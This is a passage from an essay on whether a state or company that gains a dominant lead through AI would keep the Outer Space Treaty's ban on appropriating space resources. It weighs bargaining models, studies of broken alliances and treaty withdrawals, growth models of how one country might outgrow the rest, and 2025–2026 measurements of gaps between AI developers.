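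Whether a deal can be enforced also affects how states negotiate it. If neither state expects any deal to be enforceable, neither has a reason to negotiate seriously, and each might as well concede the better terms with no intention of observing them. Fearon expects such states to discuss monitoring, sign something vague or not bargain at all. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which promises benefits to all countries without specifying how much, looks a little like one of these vague agreements. But the drafters may have left the amount open because nobody knew in 1967 what there would be to share.

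### Why anyone would sign

Two powers that foresee a betrayal may still want a deal, because neither knows which of them will be in a position to betray the other. In Moorhouse's example for Forethought, a race at even odds is worth only 100 guaranteed units to each power, while an even split gives each 5,000. Since 100 units each would make both powers as well off as the race would, they can bargain over the remaining 9,800 of the 10,000 units.

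Both powers in the example care about orders of magnitude, which amounts to having logarithmic utility. On that scale, 10,000 units are worth 4, 5,000 units about 3.7, 100 units 2 and a single unit 0.

If one power's chance of winning is p, racing is worth 4p to it, and it prefers an even split until 4p passes 3.7. This happens when its chance of winning is about 92% and the other power's is about 8%. Beyond that point, a deal is still possible but has to favour the leader. At 99%, the leader would demand at least 91% of everything, and the other power would settle for about 0.01%. The surplus left after both sides get their minimum shrinks from 9,800 units at even odds to 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning and 879 when it has a 99% chance.

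Like insurance, the deal has to be made before the outcome is known, because afterwards the winner could take everything. But a winner with logarithmic utility would gain little by doing so. Going from 5,000 units to 10,000 raises its utility by only 0.3, while the loser's falls from 3.7 to 0. A modest concern for keeping its word would be enough to stop it, even if nobody could punish it. A power that valued every unit equally would be far more tempted, but it would also have been less willing to sign, since an even gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to it and an even split only 5,000. So the powers most willing to make such a deal also have the least to gain by breaking it. This is more encouraging than the usual account of the problem, but it relies on the winner still valuing resources the same way after it has won.

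Moorhouse also considers negotiating in stages. The first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, and Moorhouse thinks this may have made agreement possible. Staging limits the harm if the parties have misjudged what they are giving up.

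But renegotiation also removes much of the insurance that an agreement provides. If two powers agree to an even split when each is equally likely to win, then reopen the terms when one has a 99% chance of winning, the leader can demand nine-tenths of everything. Both know this from the start, so each has a reason to race for the stronger position before talks resume. Moorhouse warns that the original deal might then collapse.

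### What a party that expects betrayal can do

A serious agreement requires sacrifices, such as admitting inspectors or slowing down one's own AI projects. Without them, even a doubtful deal would be worth signing. Suppose that making these sacrifices would cut a power's chance of winning from 50% to 30% if the deal later collapsed. In Moorhouse's example, the deal is worth 3.7 to that power if it holds and 1.2 if it doesn't, while refusing is worth 2. The power should sign only if it thinks the deal has at least a 32% chance of holding. If the sacrifices would cut its chance of winning to 10%, the deal would need an almost 50% chance of holding.

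It could also ask for security first. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use an AI-driven lead to threaten their survival. A reassurance has to work in a future where the United States is far less constrained than it is now, which they call the "power shift problem". A financial penalty that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. An aggressive government could also behave well until it had its advantage and then stop. Even a sincere government might change its aims or lose office to one with different aims.

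For these reasons, a cautious rival would prefer what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the later abuse difficult or impossible. Promises and penalties still leave the dominant actor with a choice. But it is hard to find a guarantee that a much more powerful actor could not later undo.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rival is uncertain. The rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If it gave each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones held, it would put the danger at one in eight. A modest reassurance could then make war look like the worse choice.

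The declining state's remaining option is to act before the shift. It may start a war because it cannot rely on the rising state's guarantees, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would put nuclear powers in this position. A state that expected its rival's AI to defeat its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional arms, hoping to keep the war limited. It would have to attack before the AI was finished.

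Their argument assumes the decisive military advantage, and they say that gradual improvement in AI would let other states keep up. They also acknowledge that rivals might hold back if they failed to see what was coming or thought they could win the race themselves.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro give another reason to doubt that an attack is inevitable. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), they point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state can decide not to make. If its rivals can see the investment clearly, their threat to attack may deter it. The danger is greatest when they cannot see it, because the state may hope to finish the weapon before they find out, and they may attack on suspicion alone, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

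## What do studies of broken treaties show?

If shifts in power lead states to break agreements, a state whose relative power has changed since it signed a treaty should be more likely to break it. Political scientists have tested this mainly on military alliances, because governments put their promises to allies in writing, wars show whether they keep them, and there have been enough alliances since 1815 for statistical analysis to be somewhat useful.

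### Promises to fight

How often allies keep their word depends on what counts as breaking it. Early studies found that allies joined a war only about 25% of the time. But *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) pointed out that many treaties apply only in particular circumstances, such as an attack by a named country. An ally that stays out of a war its treaty doesn't cover hasn't broken a promise. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) counted only what states had promised and found that they fulfilled about 75% of their commitments.

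The true figure may be even higher. The political scientist Alastair Smith argued in the 1990s that aggressors prefer to attack states whose allies look likely to abandon them, so wars test weak alliances more often than strong ones.

Leeds studied commitments from 1816 to 1944 to find out how the broken quarter differed from the rest. Alliances are hard to form, so leaders should rarely sign one they expect to break. Violations should therefore come from states that suffer little for breaking their word, or from states whose circumstances have changed since they signed. The data supported both ideas. A change in a state's power and a change in how it made policy each strongly predicted a broken commitment. Major powers and non-democracies also broke their commitments more often than other states, which Leeds attributes to their suffering less for doing so.

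The result for major powers supports the realist premise that a state risks more by breaking an agreement when the other parties are stronger. However, every major power in that period had other major powers to worry about, so the comparison covers only states that had a good deal to fear, some more than others.

### Alliances that end early

Most alliances are never tested in war, and many end in peacetime. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006), a manuscript that became a journal article in 2007, covers 304 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. In 105 of them, one side broke a major term or renounced the alliance before it was due to end. In another 75, the allies renegotiated their main obligations. The rest ended as agreed or when an outside power conquered a member, were replaced by a new treaty with the same main obligations, or were still in force in 2001.

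For each year of each alliance, Leeds and Savun compared both members with how they were when the alliance began. They measured power as a state's share of the world total on an index that combines military spending, troops, steel, energy use and population. If either ally's share had risen or fallen by more than 10%, they counted a power shift. They then estimated how much the shift raised the hazard, which is the chance that an alliance still in force ends in a given year. The table gives their results for four kinds of change. The figures for violation and renegotiation are converted from the coefficients they report.

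| Change | Hazard of any early end | Hazard of violation | Hazard of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either ally's power changed by more than 10% | +88% | +154% | +30% (could be chance) |
| Either ally's political institutions changed | +53% | +76% | +15% (could be chance) |
| Outside threat to either ally fell by more than 30% | +62% | +37% (could be chance) | +67% (weak evidence) |
| Either ally formed a new alliance with an outsider | +226% | +119% | +520% |

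Suppose an alliance has a 3% chance of being violated each year, or 26% over ten years. Raising the annual risk by 154% makes it 7.6%, or about 55% over ten years. That is a large effect, but nearly half of such alliances would still go ten years without a violation.

Power has a larger estimated effect on violation than political institutions do, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The 95% range is about +39% to +365% for power and about +4% to +196% for institutions. Leeds and Savun distrust their very large figure for new alliances, because some states look for a new partner when they already want to leave the old one.

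A change of institutions here means something like a coup or a transition to democracy, not an election won by a new party. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied changes in the social groups a government relied on for support. Among two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001, such changes made non-democracies more likely to abandon an alliance early and had no effect on democracies. So a change in what a government wants can lead it to break a treaty without any shift in power, though democratic institutions seem to reduce this effect.

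The result on power supports the realist argument less than it seems to. Leeds and Savun counted rises and falls in power together, and they did not try to establish which ally was to blame, since each usually blames the other. A state might leave because it has grown strong enough to do without its ally, or because the ally has grown too weak to be worth defending. Neither reason has much to do with escaping punishment. Alliances also promise help, which loses its value when power shifts, whereas the non-appropriation principle is a promise to leave something alone. The closest equivalent among military treaties is the pure non-aggression pact, which Leeds and Savun left out because they thought different causes applied to it. They also left out alliances with more than two members, so the sample contains nothing as broad as the Outer Space Treaty.

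The hazard of violation was 59% lower in an alliance between a major and a minor power than in one between two states of the same rank, so inequality by itself did not make alliances fragile. The usual explanation is that the major power provides protection in return for benefits such as bases or political support. Because the terms reflected unequal power from the start, neither side had much reason to break them later. This is consistent with Fearon's point that a stronger party may keep an agreement that favours it. But the Outer Space Treaty gives all its parties the same rights, and a dominant actor might need nothing from the others in return.

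The design of an alliance also mattered. Alliances that included cooperation on other subjects, such as trade, had a 62% lower hazard of violation. Formal ratification made no detectable difference. Alliances that provided for close military coordination in peacetime had about twice the hazard, although Leeds and Savun had expected such provisions to hold allies together. They had no clear explanation, but suggest that such ambitious treaties may collapse early in disputes over how to carry them out, as a planned union of Syria and Libya did in 1980–81. This is a small reason to doubt that two AI powers could secure a bargain by building a joint force to police it, as Moorhouse hopes.

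### Leaving by the front door

A state that dislikes its obligations under a treaty can often withdraw legally instead of breaking them. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas compiled the main dataset on withdrawals from international organisations, which covers 198 countries and 534 organisations. They report on the political science site Good Authority that it contains 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, and that a country left an organisation in only 2% of country-years. Their book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) argues that leaving is mostly a way of bargaining for change.

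A country is more likely to withdraw when its government's preferences have moved away from those of the other members or when it is losing power. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) that a declining country has more leverage now than it will later, so it has reason to use drastic tactics early. A rising country has reason to wait and renegotiate from a stronger position. In Powell's model, too, the declining state acts before the shift in power is complete.

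Changes in preference seem to matter at least as much as changes in power. An earlier analysis by the same two researchers, covering about 200 withdrawals since 1945, singled out diverging preferences and the tendency of one exit to prompt others. They have not found that nationalist or populist governments withdraw more often, although such governments complain more.

These findings count against a simple version of realism in which countries leave agreements as they grow stronger. They count less against the argument about AI, because a dominant actor would have finished rising and would gain nothing by waiting. It would also have little need to threaten to leave to get its way. Most withdrawals so far have looked like bargaining between countries that still needed one another. About 90% of threats to leave were not carried out, and about half of the countries that did leave later rejoined.

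Powerful countries also tend to stay in the organisations they can steer. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, only six of which were formal intergovernmental organisations. It kept its veto in the UN Security Council and remained the World Bank's largest shareholder.

The same dataset has some of the most direct evidence that power protects rule-breakers from punishment. It includes 101 cases in which an organisation suspended a member, nearly 70% of them after coups, serious election irregularities or other retreats from democracy and human rights. Good Authority reports that countries with more economic power, more oil or alliances with regional powers were significantly less likely to be suspended. Strength does not guarantee immunity, since the Council of Europe suspended Russia in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Most suspensions also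 punished governments for what they did at home, and other members may care less about that than about losing a share of the Solar System.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* that an organisation usually survives when a member leaves, but that losing a founding member makes its collapse more likely. Their research does not cover the Outer Space Treaty, because it has no secretariat. It also leaves out most arms control treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

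Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at the exit terms of major arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set a condition under which the whole treaty would lapse. Most cover one country leaving while the others stay, as does the Outer Space Treaty's withdrawal clause.

### What a high rate of compliance proves

States keep most of their treaties most of the time, and scholars explain this in two very different ways. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American scholars of international law, argued in the early 1990s that states generally intend to comply. When they fail, it is often because a rule is unclear or a government lacks the money or staff to carry it out. On this view, help and discussion work better than sanctions.

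Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. States choose which treaties to write and sign, and often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. If a country expects to emit 95 tonnes of a pollutant and promises to stay below 100, we cannot learn from its perfect compliance whether the promise restrained it.

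A better measure is what Downs and his co-authors call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain by cheating on deeper treaties, so these treaties need a stronger threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues conclude that self-interest and enforcement both play significant roles once easy cases no longer dominate the evidence. Hoffman and colleagues later reached a compatible conclusion from studies of treaties in many fields. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, they found that treaties outside trade and finance have often missed their goals, and that adding enforcement mechanisms is the main design change that might help.

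By this measure, the Outer Space Treaty was shallow on resources in 1967. But a treaty can become deeper without any change to its text. If AI made it possible to build a Dyson swarm, the ban on appropriation would require an enormous sacrifice, and the treaty would have no new provisions to match.

Two papers from 2005 tried to measure how much compliance comes from this kind of selection. Both concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that countries that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions than countries that had not. She took this as evidence that the legal commitment constrained them.

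Jana von Stein replied, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), that the countries which accepted were already different from those which did not. The IMF encouraged governments to wait until they had removed their restrictions and did not expect to need them again. Some of what made a country ready, such as its leaders' support for open markets, does not appear in economic statistics. Von Stein used a statistical model to try to account for these hidden differences, and found that accepting the obligation then had little effect.

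Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They matched countries that had accepted the article with economically and politically similar countries that had not, and still found that commitment made restrictions less likely. Neither method settles the matter, because matching deals only with differences that researchers can measure, while von Stein's model relies on assumptions about the ones they can't.

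Screening and constraint can also occur together. Governments that are not ready to keep a promise hesitate to make it, which suggests that they expect to face consequences for breaking it.

If treaties mainly screen for governments that already intend to comply, a signature is evidence of what a government wanted when it signed. That evidence is useful for a few years, but it is a poor guide to what the same country will want after an AI transition, when it may have different leaders and technology that makes space resources worth taking. The Outer Space Treaty also didn't screen its members very strictly, because a country with no rockets gave up almost nothing by joining.

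The alliance studies do not resolve this dispute, because both sides can explain why treaty violations go together with shifts in power. A shift may lead a state to break a treaty because the threat of retaliation that constrained it has weakened, or because states sign only what suits them and the shift has changed what suits them. The realist argument about AI depends on the retaliation explanation, and these studies cannot show that it is correct.

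### How far the evidence reaches

An AI-driven lead could be far larger than any shift in these data. Leeds and Savun count a rise from 20% to 23% of world capabilities the same as a rise from 20% to 90%. They reached the same conclusion with thresholds between 5% and 30%, which makes the finding more trustworthy but does not show whether bigger shifts do more damage. No state since 1816 has held even half of the world total on their index.

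The index might also miss the shift. It counts people, steel and soldiers, so a small country with the best AI could look weak on it until very late in the shift. A company or an AI system would not appear, since the data include only states.

In the repeated game, an agreement fails permanently once one side's lead passes a certain point. If real treaties behave the same way, a study of moderate power shifts will underestimate the effect of an overwhelming one. But it could also overestimate the effect, because past shifts often broke alliances when one side no longer needed the other's help, and that cause would be absent from a treaty about leaving the asteroids alone. The evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that losing the balance of power makes a breach more likely, but almost none to any particular probability.

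A power shift as fast as the one MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast would also leave less time to renegotiate. In Leeds and Savun's sample, the alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average, and allies often had time to look for new partners or propose new terms as their positions changed. Even so, renegotiation was not clearly more common after past power shifts.

The evidence on reputation from these cases is also hard to apply to a power made dominant by AI. Finke assumes that great powers will keep an AI treaty mainly to protect their reputations, unless the parties can shut down one another's AI infrastructure. A good reputation is especially valuable to a state that gains from trade with others, and Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would keep gaining from trade with countries that lack it. The states in the historical data nearly always needed others as trading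 partners or as allies in the next war. They also had to expect that a weakened rival might recover, and even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

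## How long would an AI-driven lead last?

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the atomic bomb, thought the American monopoly on it might last twenty years, but it lasted four. The realist argument has to consider both the actual and the expected length of a lead. The actual length determines when other countries can punish the leader for breaking an agreement, but how much the leader worries about that beforehand depends on how long it expects the lead to last.

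### Punishment that has to wait

Suppose that a leader's advantage has a probability h of ending in any given year, and that the other parties begin to punish an earlier breach as soon as it ends. The chance that this happens in exactly year n is h(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹, and a leader with a discount factor of δ multiplies a punishment starting in year n by δⁿ. Added up over all future years, the punishment carries a weight of

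δh / (1 − δ(1 − h)),

where a weight of 1 would mean that it started immediately. If δ is 0.95 and h is 0.1, so that the lead lasts ten years on average, the weight is about 0.66. If h is 0.01 and the lead lasts a century on average, the weight is about 0.16. For a permanent lead it is zero.

Even a weight of 0.66 may not protect an agreement, because the leader also gains from the breach until its lead ends. In the lunar mining example, a party with an overwhelming lead gets 3 a year for keeping the agreement, 9 in the year it breaks it, and 8 a year in the scramble that follows. Suppose that once its lead ends, it gets only 1 a year from the scramble, as an evenly matched party would. With δ at 0.95 and h at 0.1, the leader would gain about 35 from a breach while its lead lasts and lose about 26 afterwards, so it breaks the agreement. With h at 0.2, it would gain about 22 and lose about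 32, so it keeps the agreement. The gain and the loss are equal when h is about 0.14, which means an average lead of just over seven years.

The seven-year figure holds only for these payoffs, and two of the calculation's assumptions favour restraint. It assumes that the other powers will still care about the breach when they recover, and that the leader will have kept no gains from its years of dominance. A leader that used those years to take resources nobody could later win back would have much less to fear.

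### Binding oneself, or using the lead while it lasts

A leader that expects to decline may also want rules for its own protection, as Ikenberry argues in *After Victory*. The winner of a major war is about as powerful as it will ever be, so it has reason to accept less now in exchange for institutions that will still favour it later. Weaker states agree because those institutions also limit what the leader can do to them in the meantime.

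Suppose the leader forgoes gains of 2 a year under such an order while it is ahead and receives benefits of 3 a year from it afterwards, and δ is again 0.95. If h is 0.1, the leader forgoes about 14 in total and receives about 39. If h is 0.01, it forgoes about 34 and receives less than 10. So self-binding makes sense for a leader that expects to be overtaken within a decade or two, but makes hardly any sense for one that expects to stay ahead for a century.

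Ikenberry's argument depends on institutions outlasting the power that created them. He thinks they can because governments and companies build their plans around existing rules and find them expensive to replace. A strict believer in the balance thesis would instead expect rising states to drop the old leader's rules as soon as they can. A leader who expected this would see little point in making sacrifices to maintain those rules.

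Decline also gives a leader a reason to act quickly. The United States considered both courses during its nuclear monopoly. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority and giving up its own bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union refused. Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued for threatening the Soviets with war if they would not accept such controls, while America alone had the bomb.

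The choice between these courses depends partly on whether the leader can change h. If the leader will decline whatever it does, insurance makes sense. If it can delay its decline by sabotaging rivals or cutting off their supply of chips, it may prefer to use its advantage for that. A technological lead offers more opportunities to do this than victory in an ordinary war does.

### From months to multiples

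People usually measure AI leads in months. The advantage a one-month lead gives depends on how fast the leader is growing. If two economies follow the same path, with output doubling every D months, and one is L months ahead, the leader produces 2^(L/D) times as much as the other.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every quarter | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
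| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 8 months | 1.6 times | 6.3 times | 256 times |

World output has been doubling roughly every 30 years, and at that rate a six-month lead amounts to about 1% more output. If AI made growth much faster, the same six-month lead could become overwhelming.

Tom Davidson of Forethought asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. It could not do so under ordinary exponential growth. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow by 2% a year, the ratio will be the same in a century.

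Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any work a person can, might change this. An economy could then turn its output into more workers, in the form of chips and robots, and these would produce still more output. Davidson represents the result with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

in which Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. This is the path of an economy whose growth rate is always k times its current size, so the bigger it gets, the faster it grows. With k at 0.01, economies that start at sizes 2 and 1 develop as follows.

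| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, which is impossible. It stops being realistic before then, when the economy reaches a limit on energy, materials or how fast it can build factories. If output could never double in less than a year, for instance, the equation would fail about eighteen months before year 50, with the larger economy some 36 times the size of the smaller. Davidson thinks output might eventually double in weeks, which would keep the equation realistic for longer and let the ratio grow much larger. He also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

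The smaller economy in the table is always 50 years behind. It reaches size 2, where the larger one began, in year 50, and it would reach size 100 in year 99. The ratio rises only because the leader goes through more and more doublings in those 50 years. The argument therefore assumes that the follower has to repeat all of the leader's growth at the leader's original speed, with no help from what the leader has already found out.

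Davidson expects even a country with 90% of world output to reach the limits of technology eventually and stop growing, after which the others would catch up. Growth alone would therefore give it a long but temporary lead. The lead could become permanent if the country used it to secure something lasting, such as the resources of the Solar System.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

An economy that trades can draw on its partners' output for its own growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off from trade while everyone had the same AI, the countries producing the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. In this model, a country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output.

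Davidson considers that plausible for the leader in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70% of world output. (If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, a ratio of 25 to 75 would become 200 to 75, which is 73% of the total.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of it. But Britain's rise took generations, and it is an odd precedent for a lasting lead, because the United States had overtaken Britain by the end of the nineteenth century.

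A bloc that excluded the others would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could band together and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition. He thinks a shared ideology could still hold a bloc together, and that a single country would face less of this risk because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

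No country is self-sufficient, however. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different parts of the world and requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut everyone's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it. It could recover its earlier output in about 1.6 doublings, which would take about 19 months if output doubled every year and about seven weeks if it doubled every month. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

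This works only if the break in trade hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 of every 100 units of world output and the others produce 40. If the break cuts the leader's output to a third and theirs only to two-thirds, the leader has 20 units to their 27 or so and loses its majority. A firm such as ASML could also refuse to sell cheaply to the leader, wait six months and deal with whoever was in second place. The research group Epoch AI summarises work showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A break in trade would therefore probably suit an American leader better than a Chinese one, at least for now.

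### How fast would others catch up?

Davidson is most troubled by the objection from technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying, leaks or theft. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century because they could adopt technology that already existed.

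Britain tried to keep its technology from spreading abroad during the industrial revolution. It banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the design of cotton-spinning machines as an apprentice, sailed to the United States in 1789 anyway and within a few years was running a mill in Rhode Island.

AI has spread even faster, often because its makers helped. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power spent on an answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, a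 technique known as distillation. Buyers can also take apart a robot or chip to learn how it works.

The leader's government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose the income and might lose the customers to a rival country. To maintain a ban for long, the government would need strong control over its own economy. Davidson thinks a coup by a small group, or an alliance determined to exclude authoritarian countries, could provide the motive and coordination. Export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction, but some chips still get through. According to Stewart, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

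There is also a commercial reason to expect diffusion. AGI would give the leading country an abundance of mental labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. An American AI company could make a lot of money by showing a German factory how to build better robots, and if several such companies competed, the factory might keep most of the profit. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more robots. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States is far ahead in AI.

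Followers may still fail to keep up. If engineers need six months to take a new machine apart and learn to make it, and the leader's output doubles every month, the leader will have doubled its output six more times by the time they finish. Diffusion prevents dominance only if the time needed to copy technology shrinks about as fast as the leader's doubling time. Human copying has never sped up a hundredfold, so a follower that relied on people would gain almost nothing by copying.

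Leaks and spying should also become less useful once AIs do the research. Secrets are much harder to keep in an industry with thousands of employees who change jobs and talk to friends than in a data centre where AIs do the work. Foreign intelligence services recruit people who know secrets, and such a data centre might have nobody worth recruiting. The leader's AIs might also be better than the follower's at defending networks.

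This is a serious reply to the diffusion objection, but it is strongest when the follower has no comparable AI. A follower with advanced AI could use it to speed up copying as well as invention, and copying should be easier because the copyist starts with a working example. Spies and hackers may also account for only a small part of diffusion. Much of it comes from products and published results, and a leader that wants to earn money from its technology has to let others use it.

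It then matters how far behind the follower's AI is. If research ran at 100 times its ordinary speed, a six-month lag would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and the follower's AI might be little help in understanding what the leader had made. But software could improve in a burst and then level off, while robots and factories took many more years to multiply. In that case the follower could catch up in AI and still compete for most of the industrial growth. Nobody knows which is more likely, and Davidson says diffusion is the part of his argument he is least sure about.

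### Could one company do it?

A company would have fewer people to coordinate than a country and could more easily refuse deals that helped its rivals. Davidson imagines a company that gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by being the first to automate its own research and then buying most of the available computing power. It would control nearly all of the world's mental labour for a while, but would also need factories, machines and other physical capital.

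The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company buys $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion (2⁹ × $1 trillion), which is more than everyone else's. If its capital doubles every three months, it ends up with only $8 trillion, and if it doubles once a year, less than $2 trillion. The first result depends on extraordinarily fast growth, and it assumes that the rest of the world's capital stays constant for nine months.

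Davidson estimated that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI, and so thought the company would probably fail. He later added that he should have considered AI after a rapid burst of self-improvement, which made success more plausible to him. The company would also have to build its factories without provoking its own government, which would see industrial power on that scale as a threat to national security and could send in the police before the nine months were up.

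### The gaps in late 2026

The leading American companies are close together. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159. OpenAI's scores had risen by about a point a month, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158 for GPT-5.5 the following April, so the four companies were within about four months of one another. The margins of error are wider than the differences between the companies' scores. The top score passed from Google to OpenAI in December 2025, back to Google in February and to OpenAI again in March. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead on another index.

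Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure is compatible with a lag of several months, because models a few months apart can have similar scores.

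More recent evidence puts China closer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had matched its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grew as time passed without a better open-weight release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

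Franzen (2026) reported in October, in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, that Kimi K3.1 Pro even scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a different index from the same testing firm. It is uncertain whether China will stay this close. Ahmed (2026) suggested in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

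Estimates disagree partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on seventeen tests and found open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models in early 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 4.4. The gap is wider in hacking, which is more relevant to military power. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model matched closed models from six or seven months earlier.

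These leads are small by historical standards, but AI capabilities have been improving faster. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI, so a follower that stayed seven months behind throughout would have fallen further behind in capability.

Falling AI prices help countries that trail the leader. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a country that waits seven months pays less than a quarter of what the leader paid to run AI at the same level. If a certain level of AI were enough to threaten a dominant actor, that level would not stay expensive for long. But the leader also benefits from lower prices and can run many more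 copies of a better model for the same money, so cheaper AI spreads capabilities without necessarily changing who has the most.

A short lag does not mean that a lead will end soon, because a follower can stay three months behind indefinitely. The lead has changed hands among American companies several times in a year, so any one company's h is high. No other country took the lead from the United States from 2023 to 2025, when every frontier model was American. But three years is too short a record to show that the United States' h is low. Even with a 20% chance of losing the lead each year, it would keep it for three years about half the time.

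China also has many companies that might take the lead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China. Export controls or bad luck might stop one of these Chinese companies, but are less likely to stop them all.

A lag of three to eight months would not make anyone dominant while output doubles every few decades. If output doubled every year, the lag would give the leader only 1.2 to 1.6 times the follower's output, and the United States already has a larger advantage over most countries. If output doubled every month, the leader would have 8 to 256 times as much. The realist argument therefore depends on either much faster growth or a much longer lag than anyone has measured.

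The lag could already be longer than it looks. Raschka compares public models, and notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a leader kept its best models for its own use, rivals could not train on the models' answers and would find it harder to tell how far behind they were.

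## Would the dominant actor be a single actor?

Companies own the leading AI models, but the parties to the Outer Space Treaty are states. The realist argument that the dominant actor will keep only the promises it wants to keep does not account for this difference. It relies on the unitary-actor assumption that a state or organisation has one set of aims and one will.

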